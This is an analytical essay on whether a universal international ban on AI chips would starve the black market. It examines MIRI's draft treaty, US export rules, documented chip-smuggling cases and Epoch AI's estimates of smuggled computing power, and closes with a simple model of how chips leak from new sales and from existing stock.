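# Would a worldwide ban on AI chips cut off the black market?

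## What would a universal ban on AI chips forbid?

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers still bring them in. One 2026 estimate puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s. Some researchers have proposed a much broader restriction, in which all or nearly all states would agree to forbid AI chips outside a common system of control.

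Those who think a worldwide ban could cut off the black market argue that smugglers now depend on continued chip production and on lawful purchases in third countries, and that a ban could end both. Skeptics answer that millions of chips already exist, that insiders can divert them, and that some governments will want them badly enough to pay. The answer depends a good deal on what the ban forbids, because "ban" can mean at least three different arrangements.

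### AI chips and the units for counting them

Training or running a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. A general-purpose processor can do this slowly. An AI chip has circuits specialised for the job, and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory beside them that supplies numbers fast enough to keep them in use. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In its May 2026 *Summary* of a draft agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

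FLOP is short for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, regardless of how long it takes or what hardware it runs on. The speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second. An H100 can do 990 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, and one H100-equivalent (H100e) is the speed of one H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's AI hardware, compares chips on 8-bit numbers instead. Its *AI Chip Sales* database counts a Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100e because it can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The choice of format rarely matters much, since halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the ratio between two chips stays about the same. A larger weakness of the unit is that it is based on chips'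 specifications, and real performance can differ.

The total computation a set of chips can do depends on how long they run. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit peak do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would have taken these chips eight years.

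Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around nine tenths of the advanced logic chips inside them. The main buyers are very large cloud companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google held the most, largely in chips of its own design. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the capacity delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

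### Rules about buyers and rules about chips

Today's export controls are unilateral. One country, or a few, forbids sales to certain buyers while sales to others stay legal. The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes its main provisions. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to several groups of countries, including a group of states under a US arms embargo, among them China. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips sold there may be sent on to other countries. It also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed states. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant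 to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

Even so, much of the trade stays legal. A qualifying company headquartered in the United States can take delivery in Malaysia or Brazil without one of the new licences, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Controls of this kind restrict particular buyers, destinations or cloud customers, but they don't limit how many chips factories make for everyone else, so anyone trying to evade them has a large legal market to draw on.

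A universal ban forbids AI chips outside the agreed system, whoever owns them and wherever they are. States that have joined the agreement are called parties, and the rest are non-parties. In a reply to critics, MIRI's governance team argues that such an agreement can work without every state joining, provided that the parties control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

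### Three designs

The three designs differ in how they treat the flow of newly made chips and the stock of chips that already exist.

Under monitored production, factories continue to make AI chips, and companies in party states can still buy them. Inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, meaning one that its operator has registered with them. Unlike today, every new chip has a known location, so a missing chip should show up as a mismatch between the records and the chips in the data centre. Diversion, which means moving a chip from a lawful owner or shipment to a forbidden one, remains possible in principle because lawful owners and shipments still exist.

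Under a production halt, no factory anywhere makes new AI chips, so nobody can lawfully buy a new one. Existing chips keep working, and their owners can sell them to one another unless the rules freeze ownership. A halt also requires deciding which products must stop. MIRI's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and even hardware that wasn't designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it, and its drafters accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They do think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. That would let a factory keep making phone chips, but it would be less help in deciding whether a factory could make powerful graphics cards for games.

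The third design combines the halt with an order to power off or destroy existing chips. Either way, nobody may lawfully run an AI chip. A powered-off chip works again once somebody reconnects it, so inspectors have to keep watching it for as long as the ban lasts. If the chips are destroyed, inspectors only have to watch the factories and look for chips that owners never declared.

### What MIRI's draft permits

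*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full treaty text by MIRI that belongs to the first design. It closely follows *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both texts are meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the dangers are under control. Under the November draft, the United States and China lead a coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its rules on chips exist mainly to make those limits enforceable.

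Article V covers the existing stock of chips. It applies to any set with a combined capacity above 16 H100e if the chips share a site, work together on a task, or have connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second. Each party must find all such clusters within its jurisdiction and bring them into declared sites within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. It must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where they exist, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Companies keep their property. The owner of a large data centre can leave it in place and admit inspectors, while the owner of a small cluster may have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an owner cannot declare chips broken and then sell them.

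Sixteen H100e is a low threshold by industry standards. One Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a single rack of chips sold as a unit, exceeds it. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building also exceed it, but two come to exactly 16 and do not. MIRI compares the threshold to a well-funded university lab's computing cluster. Private owners may keep holdings at or below the threshold without declaring them, provided that they do not pool them into something larger, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for forbidden training.

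The notes to Article V on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give the reasons for that number. Very few individuals own that much hardware, and a forbidden training run on it would take about two years. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. The drafters are unsure about 1,000, and they expect that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They say the limit might still have to drop to 8 H100e.

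Article VI allows the production and sale of new AI chips to continue under monitoring. Monitoring begins when the logic and memory chips are fabricated and continues through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer, until the AI chip is in a declared cluster. A factory must stop making AI chips only if tracking is infeasible or not yet in place, and it may resume once the technical body accepts the tracking arrangements. Sales within and between parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties carry a presumption of denial.

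The agreement has stricter rules for the machines that make chips. Even a sale between parties needs the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The drafters worry that a state might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The Council may also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. The cap falls well short of a production halt, since its stated aim is to allow the replacement of ageing chips and some modest growth.

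Under MIRI's draft, a cloud company in any party state can therefore lawfully buy AI chips, and its orders are approved by default. By default, customers in non-party states may not buy chips, but they can still rent time on monitored chips inside party states unless the coalition forbids that too.

The rules for a private person who wants a handful of chips are less clear. Read literally, Article VI requires every new chip to go to a declared cluster and every sale to be authorised. But Article V requires parties only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and pooling of chips. According to the notes, the drafters decided against registering and tracking every loose chip and every sale, partly because they do not expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. They give no count to support this.

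The later versions keep this structure. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats the training thresholds and the 16-H100e line, and states more bluntly that factories and their output must be monitored "or else shut down". It leaves out the two presumptions about sales and mentions only tracking and approval. Since the summary sends readers to the full text for details, they were probably left out for brevity and not because the policy changed. The version Scher and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 has the same thresholds. The more substantial changes came earlier, between the book's treaty and the November draft. The book's treaty has no cap on output, and it lets inspectors only observe transfers between sites, whereas the November draft requires their approval beforehand.

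### The stricter designs as fallbacks

MIRI's drafters considered a full production halt. They write in the notes to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, "another approach would be to ban all production of new AI chips". Scher and colleagues repeat the passage in their own notes. They grant that a halt would carry less risk of diversion, but note that it would sacrifice the value of everything the new chips could have done outside AI research and development. They do not put a figure on this loss, but the uses permitted elsewhere in the draft include medical technology, self-driving vehicles and the continued running of existing AI models. Under a halt, inspectors would still have to check that the factories were making only non-AI chips or had closed down.

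So the drafters would halt chip production only if tracking failed to contain a black market. Anyone who argues that a universal ban would cut off smugglers' supply by stopping production is defending this fallback, and has to accept its drawbacks, which the main text of the agreement avoids.

The draft already contains part of the third design. Under Article VII, if the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or some other approved method must continually verify that they stay off. The drafters consider destroying the chips but decide against it. They estimate that if the world dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give others far more time to intervene. They still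 do not consider the extra time clearly worth the loss of all AI chips, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. If tracking failed badly enough to justify closing the factories, the case for leaving millions of existing chips in service would also be weaker.

MIRI's draft as written would thus still allow some lawful buyers, contrary to the premise that a universal ban leaves none. A production halt would end lawful purchases of new chips only. To end lawful purchases of old ones, the agreement would also have to take them out of use, forbid their sale, and drop the exemption for small holdings. If a halt were added to Article V as it stands, private owners could each keep up to 16 H100e under light supervision and sell them to one another. Sixteen H100e are worth about half a million dollars at 2025 prices, and would presumably sell for more once no factory was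 making replacements.

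## How do banned chips reach their buyers today?

Most of the banned chips that investigators have traced towards China were in servers that a manufacturer or dealer sold to a company that could lawfully buy them, often in Southeast Asia. Somebody then sent the servers on to China. How badly a universal ban would hurt this trade depends on how much of it relies on those sales and how much could continue with chips already in private hands.

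### From a lawful sale to an open market

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the 660,000 H100e figure, splits the trade into diversion and resale. Resale is the step that gets a diverted chip to a user inside China. A typical chip passes from its seller to a buyer in a third country, then to an intermediary, and then to the Chinese market. Every diversion case Epoch AI knew of involved a middleman. Even Chinese companies that arrange their own supply usually use a shell company.

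The first sale often looks legal. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States, and prosecutors said that neither destination required a licence at the time. The offence in such cases is misstating where the chips are going, or sending them on to China without a licence. Selling export-controlled chips is not a crime in China once they arrive.

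Vendors of banned chips can advertise openly, so journalists can count them. Epoch AI draws on two investigations from the summer of 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them, many of whom had dozens of chips to sell each month. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock banned chips. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

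Prices give some idea of how scarce the chips were. Epoch AI lists three brokers whose prices can be worked out from press reports. They sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, 2,400 for $120 million and 4,800 for $230 million, or about $50,000 a chip in each case. At manufacturers' prices the 2,000 chips would have cost about $50 million and the 4,800 about $180 million, so the first broker's customers paid about double and the third's paid about 28 per cent extra. These markups are fairly modest for contraband, which suggests that buyers could shop around. Buyers may also have refused to pay much more because they could rent chips abroad.

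### The charges against Greg Lui

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) summarises the indictment of Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a server dealer in California. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through the company, shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore with documents that named permissible buyers, and re-exported them to China without a licence. Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

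One alleged order was for 27 servers, which cost about $7.6 million and went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that a buyer in China had received them. Prosecutors value the servers in the whole scheme at more than $300 million. At the same price per server, that would be about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 chips if each held eight, a common configuration.

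A federal grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September 2026, and authorities arrested him on 1 October. He faces one count each of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export-control law, and conspiracy to launder money. Each conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling count up to 10. These are accusations, and an indictment does not prove how many chips arrived.

In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. If so, this route would have worked without an open market in China. But it needed a dealer who could order restricted servers in bulk without attracting much attention, and a destination he could apparently ship them to lawfully.

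### The gap in Megaspeed's inventory

Megaspeed International, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023, is a much larger but less certain case. Epoch AI cites press reports that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes), in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

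That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI thinks four fifths of them are B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, which would make the gap about 111,000 H100e. But a gap between import records and a stock count can have innocent causes. The chips may be in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody catalogued, or the owner may have sold them lawfully. Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them could have gone to China.

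On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything covered by US export rules, and officials will presume against granting one. As Bot Mutiny pointed out in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any took place.

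Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, CNA reported in *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count could show whether the chips are missing, but perhaps not where they went. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary's imported AI hardware later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

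### Estimating what got through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of the AI computing capacity in China and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied most of China's capacity. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centres, a practice US rules generally permitted when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026.

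The figure comes from two separate calculations, one based on diversion and the other on resale. A smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two results should roughly agree.

Epoch AI's diversion calculation starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and investigative reporting, which add up to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100 chips. Nearly nine tenths of that total comes from allegations about Megaspeed and the case against employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to cover undetected smuggling.

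In a rough version of the calculation, the adjustment for undetected diversion matters most. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro amount, and between none and all of the Megaspeed gap. Taking the middle of both ranges cuts the 282,000 to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which lowers the figure to 150,000. Its median guess is that 25 per cent of diversion comes to light, and dividing by that gives about 610,000. The full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity, has a median of about 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

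Most of that spread comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text of its report, but 10 to 60 in a note. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10 per cent implies about 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80 per cent about 190,000, and these two figures span nearly the whole interval. Leaving out Megaspeed would only lower the central figure from about 610,000 to 435,000.

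The detection rate comes mainly from analogy. Epoch AI considered estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but it means the most important number in the model does not come from evidence about chips. The Lui case is a small sign of how slowly such evidence emerges. He was charged in the autumn of 2026 over shipments allegedly made in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's April 2026 list has no entry under his name.

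The resale calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because journalists published fewer counts that year. It assumes each vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints for 2024 are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers whom reporters could find, and adjusting for the rest raises the total to nearly 150,000. A few very large sellers would push it much higher. The simulation gives a median of about 700,000 H100e over both years, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

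Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by averaging their random draws, giving diversion more weight because it has more cases with specific quantities. Averaging narrows the interval. It also raises the median because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the resale result than the weights alone would put it.

There are two other main public estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used their figure as the starting point for a projection for 2025. Epoch AI sets the three side by side in H100e:

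| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Both years | None | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled over the two years, compared with 378,000 when it adds the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. It assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips in 2024 were H100s or H200s, a later version of the H100. CNAS assumed 67 per cent, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwell chips, a higher share than ChinaTalk's.

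The three estimates share sources and methods, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale calculation takes its method and most of its ranges from CNAS. Only the diversion calculation has a largely separate basis, and it may count some of the same chips as the resale calculation. I am fairly confident that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of H100e, but much less confident in any particular figure.

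Epoch AI's median estimates put the number of smuggled chips at 169,000 in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, a rise of about two thirds, while their total computing power tripled. Much of the increase in computing power therefore came from smugglers getting newer, faster chips, which they could do only because factories were making them.

### The H20 episode

Nvidia developed the H20 for China to comply with earlier US export controls, which gave buyers there a legal alternative to smuggled chips. Between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent in computing capacity to about 220,000 H100s. The Commerce Department then imposed a licence requirement that amounted to a ban, and lifted the restrictions about three months later, in July.

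The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during those months. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming 55 per cent were B200s. Legal H20 imports had supplied 44,000 to 55,000 H100e a quarter, if they were spread evenly over four or five quarters. The reported smuggling was about as large as the legal supply that had disappeared.

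This doesn't show that the ban caused the smuggling. Nobody has a comparable figure for the months just before, and some of the smuggling would have happened anyway. B200s also began reaching smugglers at about the same time. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case date the first diversions of that chip to April 2025, and the *Financial Times* described it as both the most in demand and the most widely available chip on the grey market. A company that bought one may have done so because it was much faster than the H20, rather than because of the ban.

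Events after July are somewhat better evidence. Epoch AI says demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions. B200s were presumably no harder to get than before, so the fall suggests some buyers had been using smuggled chips in place of legal ones. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether grey-market sales recovered.

American permission was again not enough to restore legal sales. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow exports of the H200 to China. Two months later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

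A universal ban would remove every legal alternative at once, so on this evidence more buyers would turn to the black market. The episode is weaker evidence about whether that market could supply them, because in the spring of 2025 the resellers were selling a chip that Nvidia was also selling, in growing numbers, to lawful customers elsewhere.

### Newer rules for third countries

During 2026 the United States extended its controls further into the countries that smugglers had used as stopovers. At the end of May the Commerce Department issued guidance that its licence rules apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. According to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026), this closes off purchases by the companies' foreign branches.

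The rule of 19 November went further by requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Before that, a dealer who named a buyer in Kuala Lumpur might not have needed the government's permission. Now officials should see the proposed sale before the chips leave, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States. A dealer who invents a customer can also lie on a licence application, but would have to deceive an official to get the licence.

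The exception for American companies could become a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia. The exception would not help a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China, because exporters already need a licence to supply such a company. A company with Chinese shareholders and a genuine American headquarters is a harder case.

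According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's limits on remote access apply once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

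In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but was never enforced. American policy has thus returned to targeting risky destinations, which leaves smugglers free to look for others.

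Governments in the region have responded mostly with investigations and prosecutions. Singapore has charged a Chinese national over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, Tom's Hardware reported. Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people over another set of servers. Singapore also said it was studying the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

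It is too early to tell whether the November rule has reduced smuggling, as it had been in force for barely two weeks at the start of December. Epoch AI suggested in April that the authorities might already have reduced the flow by disrupting several large operations, but it had no figure for any reduction. A fall in seizures or prosecutions over the coming year would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that smuggling had declined or that smugglers had found routes nobody was watching.

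### What the documented cases relied on

The table below sorts the main cases by whether they relied on three things that a universal ban might remove: a lawful buyer, continuing production, and China's open market. A case relied on a lawful buyer if a company or person who could legally acquire the chips did so before they were diverted. It relied on continuing production if the chips were recent models, and probably did if they came through bulk orders for new servers. It relied on China's open market if somebody sold the chips there.

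The record strongly suggests that most banned chips start out as new chips sold to lawful buyers. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, and in each case a company in Southeast Asia ordered thousands of current-model chips. Open resale appears mainly in the cases that journalists found by talking to vendors, perhaps because court cases focus on how chips left the supply chain and reveal little about who ended up with them.

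The table may not predict the effect of a ban well, for two reasons. First, investigators are more likely to find large corporate orders, which leave invoices and customs records, than private sales of second-hand chips. Second, the smugglers in these cases operated when lawful sales were the easiest source of chips, and they might use other sources if a ban ended those sales. A few small cases already involved A100s, the model before the H100, and the smugglers may have bought those chips used.

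| Case | Allegation and status | Lawful buyer? | Continuing production? | Lawful resale in China? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e); one broker has pleaded guilty, a co-founder has pleaded not guilty and another defendant is at large | Yes | Yes, many were B200s | Brokers took part; open resale not shown | Epoch AI; EconoTimes |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for (111,000 H100e); on the US Entity List; denies wrongdoing | Yes | Yes, mostly B200s | Not shown | Epoch AI; Bot Mutiny |
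| Greg Lui | Servers worth over $300 million; indicted and arrested in autumn 2026 | Yes, his own company | Probably, given the bulk orders | Not shown; an FBI official alleges sales to the Chinese government | Kovar; Department of Justice |
| Taiwan servers | 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China; nine people indicted in August 2026 | Unclear | Yes, a recent Blackwell model | Unclear | EconoTimes |
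| Singapore servers | 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips; charges brought | Apparently | Unclear | Unclear | Tom's Hardware |
| Aperia, Li Ming, ALX Solutions and Hao Global | About 19,000 H100s across four cases; a plea deal in the Hao Global case | Yes | Probably | Not shown | Epoch AI |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s; US prosecution in Tampa | Yes, a property firm with no completed deals | Not necessarily, an older model | Not shown | Epoch AI; EconoTimes |
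| Three brokers | About 9,200 chips; press reports | Probably | Probably | Yes | Epoch AI |
| Grey market during the H20 ban | About 24,000 chips (44,000 H100e); press reports, possibly overlapping with Supermicro | Unclear | Yes, over half were B200s | Yes | Epoch AI |
| A student and a Shenzhen merchant | 66 chips, apparently A100s; press reports | Unclear | Not necessarily, an older model | Yes | Epoch AI |

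## Why might a universal ban starve the black market when export controls do not?

Smuggling is one of the main objections to export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because smuggling has undermined their enforcement. Someone who favours a universal ban can accept this and blame the smuggling on the supply of chips that export controls leave in place.

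### Three sources of supply

Black-market chips can be new ones that somebody diverts after a lawful sale, old ones that leave the existing stock, or the output of a secret factory. So for any one year

S = aN + bK + P

Here S is the computing power that reaches the black market, in H100e. N is the year's lawful sales of new chips, and a is the share of those sales that smugglers divert. K is the stock at the start of the year, and b is the share of it that leaks out. P is secret production.

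Export controls act almost entirely on a, the share of chips diverted. Customs officers and prosecutors try to lower it while N, the number of chips sold each year, grows as fast as the factories can expand. If they halve the share diverted while sales double, smugglers get as many chips as before. Each year's sales also add to K, the stock of existing chips.

Under monitored production, tracking lowers a, and a cap on output can lower N. A production halt makes N zero, so aN is also zero, however bad the police are at catching smugglers. This is the main attraction of a halt. Destroying the existing chips reduces K to whatever the inspectors fail to find. P depends on whether anyone could run a hidden factory, and we assume for now that nobody can.

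Most of the numbers in this illustration are invented. The world has 20 million H100e, and factories sell another 10 million a year. Smugglers divert 3 per cent of new sales, about the same as the smuggled share of world capacity in Epoch AI's median estimate. Each year 0.2 per cent of the existing stock also leaks, half of it from 400,000 H100e whose owners would never declare them. A tenth of the stock wears out every year. Under monitored production, factories make only enough to replace the chips that wear out, and smugglers divert 0.3 per cent of the new chips.

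| Arrangement | From new sales (aN) | From the stock (bK) | Total in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 3% of 10 million = 300,000 | 0.2% of 20 million = 40,000 | 340,000 |
| Monitored production | 0.3% of 2 million = 6,000 | 0.2% of 20 million = 40,000 | 46,000 |
| Production halt | 0 | 0.2% of 20 million = 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Halt and destruction of declared chips | 0 | 5% of 400,000 = 20,000 | 20,000 |

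Most of the reduction comes from new sales. The example slightly understates the effect of inspectors, since it assumes that registering and guarding existing chips doesn't reduce leakage.

In the first year a halt does only slightly better than monitored production, but the difference grows. Under monitored production, new chips replace the worn-out ones, so 46,000 H100e can leak every year indefinitely. Under a halt the stock shrinks, so the same leakage rate yields fewer chips each year. If K is the initial stock, b the share that leaks each year and w the share that wears out each year, the total that ever leaks is about K × b/(b + w). In this example that is 390,000 H100e, little more than one year's smuggling under export controls. Cumulative leakage under monitored production would pass that total in the ninth year.

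The chips that black-market buyers already have wear out as well, so these buyers need new supplies just to keep the capacity they have.

### Who makes this argument

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument. MIRI's treaty notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* come closest. They say that a halt would carry less risk of diversion, but they don't predict that it would end smuggling.

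The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that chips break down with use and become obsolete, so a state outside the agreement that can neither import nor make them should have fewer useful chips over time. The same reasoning applies to a smuggler's customers. But the team also worries that states in the agreement might secretly collaborate with states outside it, and a state that did so could supply them with chips.

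In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations inside monitored facilities, getting every new chip into such a facility, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to look for hidden chips "only at agreement entry", because the hidden stock can't grow later. They expect that tracking could achieve this today. If it failed, they think governments could still halt production, since it depends on only a handful of factories and suppliers.

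The paper acknowledges that somebody could still take chips in transit, which gets easier as the number needed for a violation falls. It also leaves legal and commercial obstacles out of its analysis. Searching only at the start works only if declared chips stay where they are. An employee who removes chips from a declared data centre in the agreement's third year adds to the hidden stock without any new production. Controlling new chips therefore stops diversion from new production (aN) but not from existing stock (bK).

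MIRI's drafters, Scher and colleagues, also consider the objection that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, making the old ones hardly worth finding. They answer that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. In the first year of the imaginary halt, 40,000 H100e leak, about an eighth of what leaks under export controls. If somebody assembled them into one cluster, they could still reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A ban could therefore leave a black market that is tiny by commercial standards but still dangerously large.

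### What changes when nobody may lawfully buy

Under export controls, a smuggler can begin with an ordinary purchase. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how the buyer is often a shell company in a country that the controls don't cover. Two groups that wanted stricter export controls, without proposing a universal ban, also saw lawful sales in other countries as the way around the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that largely removing controls on countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. The AI company Anthropic argued that delaying the AI Diffusion Rule would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries.

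According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use the chips after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but the controls themselves provide neither ability. If a production halt also banned the resale of old chips, every order would be illegal, so officials wouldn't have to tell honest orders from dishonest ones. Monitored production loses much of this advantage because a corrupt data-centre operator could still place a lawful order, though inspectors would expect to see the chips arrive.

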